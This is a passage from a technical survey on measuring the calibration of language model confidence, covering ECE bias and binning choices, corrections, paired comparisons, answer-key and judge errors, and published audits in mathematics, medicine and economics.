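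The average gap is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the bin size. With 100 answers at 0.5 confidence, it is 0.04, and with 1,000 it is just over 0.01.

Even if the base model in the invented audit were perfectly calibrated, with 30 answers at 0.94 confidence, 80 at 0.80 and 90 at 0.46, its ECE would average about 0.038. The measured 0.048 is barely higher. For the post-trained model, the same calculation gives about 0.03, compared with a measured 0.236. If the auditor had sorted the base model's 200 answers into 20 bins of ten, perfect calibration would have produced an ECE of about 0.11.

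An auditor can find this baseline for any set of answers by simulation. Each run keeps the original confidences, randomly marks each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, and calculates ECE. This is repeated a few thousand times. A measured ECE in the middle of the simulated values is no evidence of miscalibration. Lane describes a more general version of this procedure, called consistency resampling.

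Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with confidences modelled on those of an image classifier. When samples of 200 answers were sorted into 15 equal-width bins, the measured calibration error was systematically large. They also simulated audits of miscalibrated models. With fewer than 500 answers, an auditor could reliably detect only errors above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. These thresholds come from simulated confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they are only a rough guide for language models, whose confidences cluster near 1. They suggest that an audit with a few hundred questions can find gross overconfidence but can't show that a model is well calibrated.

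Some published comparisons use fewer answers than that. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) measures ECE on 40 to 50 usable answers per condition, and warns that its values of 0.050 with moderate reasoning and 0.044 with none are indistinguishable. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) recalculates ECE on random subsets of a 771-item set and finds that it varies far more between subsets of 50 items than between subsets of 500.

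### Choosing the bins

Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each and increases the upward bias in ECE. Very wide bins bias it downward, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. In the invented audit, the base model's lowest bin covers all confidences below 0.7, with a mean confidence of 0.46 and a gap of only 0.049. Suppose half of its 90 answers have a confidence of 0.30 and 18 of them are right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.62 and 19 are right. The model is then underconfident by 0.10 on the first half and overconfident by 0.20 on the second. Splitting the bin into these halves raises the ECE of the whole audit from 0.048 to 0.093.

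Kumar and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling noise, binning can only lower the measured error, and they construct a case in which it falls from at least 0.49 to zero. They also recalibrated an image classifier and tested it on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, the measured error was about 0.02, but they used finer bins to show that the true error was at least twice that.

The best number of bins depends on the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives bounds on the total bias and finds the number of bins that minimizes them. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of ECE that sets the number of bins to the cube root of the number of answers, rounded down, which gives 5 bins for 200 answers and 20 for 8,000.

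The auditor must also decide where to put the bin boundaries. Equal-width bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, are the usual choice. Equal-size bins, each with the same number of answers, gave less biased estimates in all of Roelofs and colleagues' comparisons. The classifiers they studied, like language models, were often very confident, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and left so few in the others that their measured accuracy was mostly noise.

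Equal-size bins, however, have two drawbacks for this kind of audit. First, when a model states exactly 100% on two-thirds of the questions, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Dai and Wang's test, identical confidences are split among several bins, and any difference in accuracy between those bins is due to chance. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* handles such answers by adding an eleventh bin, for confidences of exactly 1, to ten equal-width ones. Second, the boundaries depend on the model. In the invented audit, the post-trained model's 50 most confident answers all lie above 0.9, while the base model's include 20 below 0.9. A user who wants to know whether to trust an answer given at 0.9 or above needs fixed boundaries. A sensible compromise is to choose both binning methods before looking at the results, report the bins with fixed boundaries, and calculate ECE with equal-size bins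 as a check.

The choice of bins hardly affects the ECE of a badly overconfident model, but it matters more the closer a model is to calibration. Kong and colleagues calculated the ECE of the post-trained Qwen3-8B on a revised version of the MMLU exam using three bin counts, each with equal-width and equal-size bins. All six schemes gave 0.127, as one would expect if the model was overconfident in practically every bin, since ECE then equals mean confidence minus accuracy. After they corrected the model's confidence with their own method, the same six schemes gave values from 0.035 to 0.071.

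### Corrected and smoothed versions

Since the upward bias is predictable, an auditor can estimate it and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues analyse a correction from weather forecasting that works on the squared error:

debiased squared error = Σ (nₘ / n) × [(confₘ − accₘ)² − accₘ(1 − accₘ) / (nₘ − 1)].

The subtracted term estimates how large the squared gap would be from chance alone. For the invented base model, the squared error is 0.0023 and the correction is 0.0026, which leaves −0.0003. A true squared error can't be negative, so this result is best read as showing no miscalibration distinguishable from noise. For the post-trained model, the correction only lowers the squared error from 0.057 to 0.053, or from 0.238 to 0.230 after taking square roots. Kumar and colleagues show that with the correction, the number of answers needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to the square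 root of the number of bins, rather than to the number of bins itself.

Ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, for which there is no such simple formula. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes a workaround, also from Kumar and colleagues. The method treats each bin's accuracy as the centre of a bell curve whose width depends on the number of answers, estimates how much random draws from that curve would inflate ECE, and subtracts that amount from the measured ECE.

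Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. Their method starts with two equal-size bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. It assumes that a model's true accuracy doesn't decrease as its confidence rises. In their simulations, this estimate was more accurate than the debiased one for miscalibrated models but less accurate for perfectly calibrated models. Both were more accurate than ordinary ECE.

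Smoothed versions don't use bins. Each answer has a residual, y − c, and the auditor averages the residuals of answers with similar confidence, giving closer answers more weight. This produces a continuous curve instead of a handful of points. Instead of choosing bins, the auditor must choose how wide a range of confidence to average over, as *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) points out, and a poor choice can bias the result. An older smoothing method had by far the largest bias of the methods Roelofs and colleagues tried on realistic data. A newer one, smooth ECE, sets the range automatically from the data, according to *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025).

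### Comparing two models on the same questions

To find out whether post-training changed anything, the auditor needs an interval for the difference between the two models, rather than a separate interval for each. Both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so comparing them question by question removes much of this shared variation.

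In the invented audit, the number of correct answers rose from 124 to 126 out of 200. Suppose the models differed on 30 questions, with only the post-trained model right on 16 and only the base model right on 14. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy is then about −4 to +6 percentage points. If the auditor ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples, it would be about −9 to +11. Even the narrower interval includes a gain of 6 points, so 200 questions are far too few to conclude that accuracy did not rise. The auditor can say at most that any gain was probably small. The rise in overconfidence, 0.188, is more than three times the margin of error on the accuracy change, so chance differences in the grading outcomes can't explain it.

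ECE is not a simple average over questions, so it has no standard formula for such an interval. The usual solution is a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take both models' answers to the drawn questions and calculate the difference between their ECEs.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

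If questions share a drawing or a case, step 1 should draw whole cases.

The bootstrap does not remove the bias in ECE. Repeated questions make each resample noisier than the original set, which inflates ECE further. This inflation cancels in the difference between two models only if both fill their bins in similar ways. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals for accuracy were too narrow in samples of 100 or fewer. It is useful to also report an interval for the difference in overconfidence, which is a plain average and so doesn't depend on the choice of bins.

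The smaller the difference in ECE between two models, the more questions are needed to detect it. Kong and colleagues took base and post-trained versions of three open models, drew 1,000 random subsets of a given size from each of three question sets, and looked for the smallest size at which the post-trained version had the higher ECE in at least about 97.5% of the subsets. In eight of the nine comparisons, fewer than 200 questions were enough on average. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where ECE on the full set was 0.009 before post-training and 0.261 after, about 48 were enough. For Ministral 3 8B on common-sense questions, where ECE rose from 0.135 to 0.169, 750 were needed. The figure of 750 may be too low for an auditor starting from scratch, because subsets of a fixed set of questions resemble one another more than fresh samples would.

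### The constant guess

A model that gives every answer its own overall accuracy as its confidence has a calibration error of zero, as Matta and colleagues pointed out. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested this on an image classifier. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as its confidence on 40,000 others. Its ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, lower than with any of the three standard correction methods they tried, and its smooth ECE fell just as far. Accuracy stayed at 85% because the classifier's answers did not change. In a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE, as many do, this would have looked like a large improvement.

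The Brier score exposed the constant guess by worsening from 0.227 to 0.275. Chidambaram and Ge therefore urge researchers always to report a score of this type alongside ECE. But the Brier score would not expose a constant guess in the invented audit. If the post-trained model gave 0.63 to every answer, its Brier score would improve from 0.279 to 0.233, because its original confidences were so inaccurate that replacing them with a constant helps. Only the AUROC, which would fall from 0.61 to 0.50, would show that the new confidences can't distinguish one answer from another.

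A milder form of the same problem affects easy question sets. A model that is right 95% of the time and assigns 0.97 confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0.02, so a low ECE on an easy set is weak evidence of how the model would do on a hard one.

### Calibration for groups of questions

Errors can also cancel between groups of questions in the same bin. Finer bins do not help if the confidences are identical, as with the model that gave 0.80 to every answer and was right on 65% of the engineering questions and 95% of the history questions. The remedy is to calculate the gaps separately for each group. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, define the group-wise error as

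E[ |P(answer correct | confidence, group) − confidence| ],

where E is the average over all questions and answers. With bins, this amounts to giving each combination of group and bin its own gap and weighting the gaps by the number of answers. The engineering and history model has an ECE of zero and a group-wise error of 0.15.

An auditor can group the questions by subject, such as beams or foundations, or have a computer form the groups. Manggala and colleagues used a small language model to convert each question and answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then repeatedly split the collection to keep similar items together. Groups chosen by subject are easier to interpret. An auditor who tries many groupings and reports the worst group will find one that looks poorly calibrated by chance, even if the model is calibrated.

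Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this distortion directly in *ProbabilityBench* by building simulated worlds in which they know the true probability that a given answer is right. Direct measurement is normally impossible because nobody knows that probability. In one world, a hidden rule determines whether a journal accepts a paper, and a short memo contains some of the facts the rule uses. The exact probability of acceptance given the memo follows from the rule. Another world works the same way for companies that may default on their debts.

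They then scored the true probabilities as if they were a model's predictions. The measure was based on the worst combination of group and bin, weighted by its share of the cases, using ten bins and about 50 overlapping groups. The true probabilities should score exactly zero, but the estimate was above zero at every sample size they tried, in both worlds, and fell as the sample grew. This is partly because choosing the worst combination favors those whose errors are large by chance.

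Predicting the overall acceptance rate for every paper is perfectly calibrated on average. On the group-wise measure, however, this constant guess scored much worse than a simple statistical model that used the facts in the memos, because acceptance rates differ between groups.

A group-wise audit therefore needs far more questions than an ordinary one. Manggala and colleagues suggest at least 50 answers per bin when correcting a model's confidence. By that standard, 200 questions are enough for four bins for the whole field, or two bins for each of two subfields. Even then, a perfectly calibrated bin of 50 answers at 0.5 confidence will show an average gap of almost 0.06 between confidence and accuracy by chance.

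## Choosing the questions and grading the answers

The invented audit assumed that its 200 structural engineering questions were well chosen and correctly graded. In a real audit, poorly chosen questions or a faulty answer key can make a well-calibrated model look badly overconfident.

### What the questions stand for

A domain slice represents only some of the questions in its field. For example, the questions engineers ask at work differ from those in a licensing exam. A difference in difficulty alone can change the result. If a model is overconfident by 0.02 on easy questions and by 0.20 on hard ones, its average overconfidence is 0.056 on a slice that is 80% easy and 0.164 on a slice that is 80% hard.

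An auditor who uses a published question set also accepts its mix of difficulties. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated question difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly from the success rates of 12 models of varying ability. They then measured how far the questions in a set would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread over that scale. The distance was 0.157 for MedQA (medical exam questions), 0.121 for the physics part of MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 0.080 for GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions). An uneven spread is acceptable if it matches the intended use, so the auditor has to state that use.

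The name of a field also leaves open which questions to include. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) counts 182 of them as physics, or 228 with neighbouring subjects such as biophysics. Excluding questions with images left 178 of the 228, excluding multiple choice, where a model can guess, left 144, and excluding questions that tested recall left 99. Those 99 represent multi-step physics problems with short answers, a much narrower population than "physics".

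Publication dates matter because a model may have memorised questions that were in its training data. Memorisation tends to raise accuracy and confidence together, so a model can look well calibrated on old questions and still be overconfident on new ones. The usual safeguard is to use unpublished questions or ones written after the model's training data ends. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used 50 theoretical physics problems from experts, with answers that were not publicly available. Some of these experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so a leak was still possible.

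### Questions chosen because models fail

Phan and colleagues tested every submitted question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and human reviewers chose the final set from those. This is a sensible way to build a hard exam, but it inflates the models' measured overconfidence.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 100 wrong. If the auditor keeps only those 100, the model's accuracy on them is zero and its overconfidence is 0.9. This selection also raises the measured overconfidence of other models, to the extent that they make the same mistakes. If a second model has the same confidence and overall accuracy but gets 40 of those 100 questions right, its overconfidence on them is 0.5.

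The first eight models that Phan and colleagues report on answered 2.7% to 13.4% of the exam's questions correctly and had calibration errors of 73% to 89%. (Their measure resembles ECE but squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end.) The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out, a model that was always right but stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 100%. With accuracy this low, though, nearly all of the error has to be overconfidence. Phan and colleagues note that the low accuracy is partly by design. The same must be true of the calibration errors, since the questions were ones that similar models had already got wrong, and the overconfidence may be far smaller on ordinary questions in the same fields.

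Removing the questions that models answer correctly also raises the share of faulty questions, because models' answers are marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. If 20 of 1,000 submissions have a wrong key and models get 80% of the others right, the filter keeps 196 sound questions and all 20 faulty ones. The share of wrong keys rises from 2% to 9%, and reviewers then have to find the faulty questions.

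Chandra and colleagues asked for hard problems but did not exclude those that AI systems could solve, because they wanted the set to represent research problems. An audit that compares a base model with its post-trained version also needs to keep questions that the models answer correctly. If the auditor picks questions that the post-trained version got wrong, that version will look worse than the base model even if the two are equally well calibrated.

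### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 95 right. If the key is wrong for a random 10% of the questions, the grader will mark about 9.5 of those 95 answers wrong. Measured accuracy falls to about 0.855, and the model appears overconfident by about 0.095. For a true accuracy a and a share e of wrong keys,

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e),

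provided that no wrong answer happens to match a wrong key. The loss, a × e, is largest where the model is most often right. In a bin with a true accuracy of 0.50, the same key would cost only 0.05. Wrong keys therefore lower the top end of a reliability diagram most, exactly as overconfidence in the model's surest answers would.

Wrong keys also cause a larger share of apparent errors as models improve. If 5% of keys are wrong, they cause about 7% of the apparent errors for a model that is right 60% of the time, and about 71% for a model that is right 98% of the time.

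Meyer and colleagues ran into this problem in their trivia test, which first graded answers by matching them against a list of accepted ones. The matching treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers, and one answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors when the model's answer of eight was right. Fixing such errors raised measured accuracy by four percentage points for DeepSeek Flash and three for Claude Sonnet 5. With one disputed question about the origin of French fries also dropped, the overall rise was from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek Flash and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Claude Sonnet 5. Apparent calibration also improved substantially. But the researchers inspected only answers marked wrong, so their check could raise measured accuracy but not lower it.

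Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, directly measured how correcting faulty benchmark items affects calibration. They reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, passed 668 as published, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided. On items with a repaired question or answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63% to 28%. On the whole text-only set, its calibration error fell from 45% to 36%. Corrected answer keys don't account for all of the improvement, because some questions were also reworded. The reviewers also used model answers to help identify faulty items, which may have biased the repairs in the models' favor.

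The rate of errors in answer keys can differ by field. Among the items that did not pass as published, Zhai and colleagues judged more than a third of the answers in mathematics and in biology and medicine to be wrong. In physics and engineering, they could not settle about two-thirds or more of such items. An auditor who checks the answer keys for a domain slice but not for its control set may therefore mistake a difference in key errors for a difference in calibration.

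In the most detailed check of this kind, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 250 questions from four physics sets on which the original graders had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. The experts attributed 143 rejections to a flawed question or key, 95 to a grader failing to recognise a correct answer, and only 12 to the model. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key expressed the same quantity as √6P/18.

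These attributions are less certain than they look, because two reviewers disagreed on 56 of the 196 questions that both examined, and a third had to decide. The check was also one-sided. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the team looked for flaws only in questions that the model had failed in the run used for the review. They removed 86 of the 202 questions as flawed, and the model's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But in CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, experts checked every question, repaired 29 and dropped one. Accuracy still rose, from 61.0% to 87.2%, so one-sided checking cannot fully explain these increases.

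Chandra and colleagues had the same experience with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It solved 49 of their 50 problems, but they had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case the model's answer was right. The marking errors came from the answer keys, since nearly all the answers were numbers, a format chosen so that no second model would have to judge whether two formulas were equivalent.

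### Grading only some of the answers

Without a reliable answer key, experts have to grade the answers by hand, and they may have time for only some of them. Grading only the answers the model was unsure of would miss its confident errors. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) instead grade a random sample from each confidence bin.

If bin m holds nₘ of the n answers, it contains nₘ × accₘ right ones. Adding these up over the bins and dividing by n gives

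overall accuracy = Σ (nₘ / n) × accₘ.

The auditor doesn't know accₘ, but grades gₘ randomly chosen answers from the bin and finds that a share rₘ of them are right. Every answer in the bin has the same chance of selection, so rₘ equals accₘ on average. It follows that

estimated accuracy = Σ (nₘ / n) × rₘ

equals the overall accuracy on average. The confidence values serve only to sort the answers, so the estimate is unbiased even if they are badly miscalibrated.

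The post-trained model in the invented audit had 120, 50 and 30 answers in its three bins, with accuracies of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. Suppose the auditor grades 20 answers from each bin and finds 14, 12 and 8 right. Pooling these grades gives 34/60, or 0.57, which is too low because the least accurate bin makes up a third of the graded answers but only 15% of all answers. Weighting each bin's accuracy by its share of all answers gives 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.63, the model's true overall accuracy.

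How the auditor divides the grading among bins affects the size of the chance error, which is typically about

√[ Σ (nₘ / n)² × (1 − gₘ / nₘ) × accₘ(1 − accₘ) / gₘ ].

With 20 grades per bin, this is 6.1 percentage points. If the auditor divides the same 60 grades in proportion to bin size (36, 15 and 9), it falls to 5.1 points, because the top bin has 60% of the weight in the estimate and now gets 36 grades instead of 20.

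Choi and colleagues simulated such audits 5,000 times with GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, on which its accuracy is 80.54% according to the published key. With 200 graded answers, the typical error was 4.56 points when they graded the same number of answers from every bin and 2.46 points when they graded each bin in proportion to its size. The best possible division, which requires knowing the bin accuracies beforehand, gave an error of 2.41 points. The standard formula gives an error of about 2.8 points for 200 answers drawn at random without bins, so sorting by confidence reduced the error a little with proportional division and increased it considerably with equal division.

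An audit of calibration also needs the accuracy of each bin, and proportional division leaves only nine grades in the lowest bin, too few for a precise estimate. A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum number of grades for every bin and divide the rest in proportion to bin size. The weighted estimate stays unbiased under any division chosen before grading starts. The ECE weights should likewise come from the number of answers in each bin, not the number graded.

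### Grading by a second model

A second language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check 100 biographical claims against Wikipedia articles. It labelled 20 claims as contradicted, and the researchers overturned 15 of those labels after checking them by hand.

Two rates describe such a judge. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the true accuracy is a, the judge accepts a share

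q = s × a + f × (1 − a)

of all answers. Solving for a gives the correction

a = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and accepts 82% of a model's answers overall. The corrected accuracy is (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.80.

The raw rate is off by only two points here, but the error varies from bin to bin. This judge would accept 62.5% of the answers in a bin with a true accuracy of 0.50, and about 92% in a bin with a true accuracy of 0.95. Without the correction, a perfectly calibrated model would look underconfident in its low bins and slightly overconfident in its highest bins.

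*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating the judge's two rates from a sample that people have also graded. These rates may depend on which model's answers the judge is grading, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of rates for several models without justification. If a judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers from a post-trained model than from its base model, using the same rates for both would produce a false gain in accuracy.

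The human grades needed to estimate these rates can cost more than the judge saves. In the best case, with unlimited free judgments, Choi and colleagues derive the number of human grades needed with the judge, divided by the number needed for plain random grading at the same precision:

[a√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − a)√(f(1 − f))]² / [(s − f)² × a(1 − a)].

For the judge in the example, which is right about 90% of the time, the ratio is 1.05, so it saves nothing. The researchers had each of eight models judge the other seven on MMLU-Pro, and only 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio below 1. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, no pair did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human grades as grading without it. The most favourable pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, would have saved about 31% of the human grades.

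Even these figures are optimistic, because estimating the false-positive rate requires answers known to be wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time, people have to grade about 500 of its answers to find 100 wrong ones. Human graders also make mistakes, and the auditor can apply the same correction to them if their error rates can be estimated.

### Decisions to make before the audit

Exclusions should follow a written rule that applies to every question, whether or not the model got it right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports that 16 of the 99 questions examined closely had a wrong or unphysical reference answer, so finding faults partway through an audit is normal. The auditor can report results with and without the excluded items, such as the 13 conjectures dropped from the list of 100 in geometric analysis.

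An audit also needs a rule for grading refusals. If the invented post-trained model refused 20 of the 74 questions it didn't get right, its accuracy would be 0.63 with refusals counted as failures and 0.70 without them. Dropping refusals can also mean that two models are compared on different sets of questions. It is safer to report the share of questions answered, the accuracy over all questions, and the calibration on the questions that both models answered. In their main comparisons on MMLU-Pro, Choi and colleagues excluded models that gave valid answers to fewer than 80% of the questions.

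An expert should judge any reply that a question has no answer, because such a reply is not necessarily a refusal. Ansari and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about an electron's time of flight that gave neither a distance nor any timing data. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly replied that the answer could not be determined, although the answer key listed 33 nanoseconds. But GPT-6 Astra, without internet access, wrongly rejected two of Chandra and colleagues' problems as impossible.

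The auditor should settle the number of grades per bin and the rules for units, rounding and equivalent formulas before seeing any results, as with the bin boundaries. Graders should not see the model's confidence, since they might check a confident error more carefully than a hesitant one. When graders recheck grades, they should include a random sample of answers marked right, because an error in the answer key can also give credit for a wrong answer.

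## What audits in technical fields have found

Published audits measure different kinds of confidence. Some record a model's confidence in an answer it has finished, and others its confidence that it can solve a problem it has not yet attempted. A few use a looser measure, such as how hard a problem looks.

### Mathematics

In August 2026, Khaitan and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, all of which it had to rate as at least 50% likely to be within its reach. They asked for half to be little known in the field and half somewhat known. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success, then worked on the list for about three weeks using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers accepted a solution only after a separate copy of the model had checked it. Every accepted proof has a version in Lean, a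 language that lets a computer check each step, though some of these versions assume geometric facts without proving them.

The results for the 87 problems in the main analysis were as follows:

| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
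| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 |

The model's forecasts add up to about 54 solutions, but it found 9. It was overconfident in every bin, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 0.5 for every problem. Even in the 0.80 to 0.89 bin, the 95% Wilson interval for the share solved was 0.14 to 0.69, entirely below the bin's mean forecast.

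The exclusions make little difference to this result. Eight of the 100 problems already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, including two that the model itself had solved while compiling the list. Five more were misstated. Two of these left out a condition, and the model answered the question as written rather than the one the mathematicians had meant.

| Problems counted | Number | Solved | ECE | AUROC |
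|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 100 | 13 | 0.494 | 0.709 |
| Open at the time of the forecast | 92 | 11 | 0.495 | 0.660 |
| The same 92, with the two loophole answers as failures | 92 | 9 | 0.517 | 0.718 |
| Without the five faulty statements | 87 | 9 | 0.513 | 0.714 |

The two loophole answers had forecasts of 0.50 and 0.65, and counting them as successes lowers the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.660. Eight of the nine real solutions were to lesser-known problems, so the study provides almost no evidence on how well the forecasts rank better-known problems.

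The model chose the problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or more. This biases the results less than choosing problems because a model failed on them, since a perfectly calibrated model would solve about 60% of the problems it rated at 0.60. But if forecasts are noisy, selecting high ones will include many that are too high by chance, and the model will look more overconfident than it would on a random set of open problems. The request for 100 problems may also have inflated some forecasts. More than 20 were exactly 0.50, the lowest value allowed, which would be consistent with the model running out of promising problems.

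A forecast is also different from confidence in a finished answer. The model produced answers to only 11 of the 92 open problems, and all 11 were correct for the problem as written, though a second copy of the model had screened them. On most of the others, it reported only partial progress. The model might have looked well calibrated if the researchers had asked for its confidence in its finished proofs. Its forecasts failed because it repeatedly treated a plausible way of simplifying a problem as a route to a full proof.

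Some models are much better calibrated on a task with finished answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. At the highest of the five confidence levels, confidence and accuracy differed by 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. But Claude's largest difference at any level was 0.22, and some other models, including Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had differences of 0.7 to 0.9.

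### Medicine

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Arabic-centred Jais-adapted-7B-chat, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice exam questions. A model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen option.

Qwen answered 68.9% of the English questions with more than 0.99 confidence and got 65.6% of those right. At that confidence, fewer than 20 of these roughly 1,940 answers should have been wrong, but about 670 were. Errors in the answer key could explain only part of this gap. If the key were wrong for 10% of these questions, the true accuracy would still be about 73%. In Arabic, Qwen answered 54.6% of the questions with more than 0.99 confidence and got 52.0% of those right.

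Mariya then applied temperature scaling, which flattens all of a model's probabilities by one fitted amount. Each scaled ECE below averages 20 random splits of the questions, with one half used to fit the amount and the other to measure the error.

| Model and language | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | ECE after scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.561 | 0.948 | 0.386 | 0.068 | 0.734 |
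| Qwen, Arabic | 0.430 | 0.916 | 0.486 | 0.035 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 0.369 | 0.611 | 0.242 | 0.042 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.308 | 0.618 | 0.309 | 0.042 | 0.579 |

Scaling removed between 82% and 93% of the calibration error. It changed no answers, so accuracy stayed the same. The AUROC also stayed the same, because Mariya ranked answers by the difference between the log-probabilities of the top two options, and scaling divides all these differences by the same number.

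The scaled bins for Qwen in English, from one split, show what the correction achieved:

| Mean confidence | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.287 | 19 | 0.368 |
| 0.358 | 180 | 0.322 |
| 0.452 | 277 | 0.361 |
| 0.549 | 244 | 0.471 |
| 0.652 | 248 | 0.621 |
| 0.752 | 271 | 0.749 |
| 0.828 | 169 | 0.923 |

Most of the raw confidences were above 0.99 but differed in their later decimals, and scaling spread those differences over a useful range. Keeping only the 20% of English answers with the highest confidence would have cut the error rate from 43.9% to 9.8%, with or without scaling. After scaling, the top bin is underconfident, and a single fitted number can't correct that without making other bins worse.

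The low ECE after scaling is much less informative for Jais. In Arabic, 98% of its scaled confidences fell into two bins, with means of 0.27 and 0.33, so it gave almost every answer nearly the same confidence, close to its overall accuracy of 0.31. Keeping only the top-ranked 20% of its Arabic answers would still have left an error rate of 54.3%.

On Arabic questions, Jais often answered with an Arabic letter, and the Latin letters received less than half the probability. Counting the Arabic letters as well changed the chosen option on 35.4% of the questions but barely changed accuracy, ECE or AUROC.

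These results come from two small models, run in a compressed form with one prompt each, so they provide little evidence of how a frontier model would do on the same exams. They also don't show that Arabic causes worse calibration, because the two question sets differ in subject, level and number of options. No fluent Arabic reader checked the Arabic questions.

### Economics

Work in medicine measured confidence as a probability, but *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) used a rating of difficulty instead and combined it with an experiment. The experiment used 60 unpublished problems in graduate microeconomics, each with one verified answer. Every problem had a clean version and a version with a red herring, a passage of about 37 words that looks relevant but has no bearing on the answer. Each version came with and without a request for an explanation. Thirty-eight models answered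 all four combinations five times, which gave 45,402 graded answers. Because each problem appears with and without the red herring, differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the red herring's effect.

Accuracy was 58.7% on the clean versions. The red herring lowered it by 12.3 percentage points overall and hurt 37 of the 38 models. Models that reason at length by default lost 11.4 points and those with no such mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Another language model, Grok 4.3, graded most of the answers, but the loss was 21 points among the answers that a fixed rule could grade.

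In a separate call, each model rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. Akimitsu divided the ratings of the clean versions into four groups:

| Difficulty rating | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, red herring | Loss | Never solved when clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 0.666 | 0.490 | 0.176 | 14.2% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 0.677 | 0.534 | 0.143 | 12.8% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 0.594 | 0.491 | 0.102 | 20.4% |
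| 7.6 to 9.5 | 0.381 | 0.320 | 0.061 | 42.3% |

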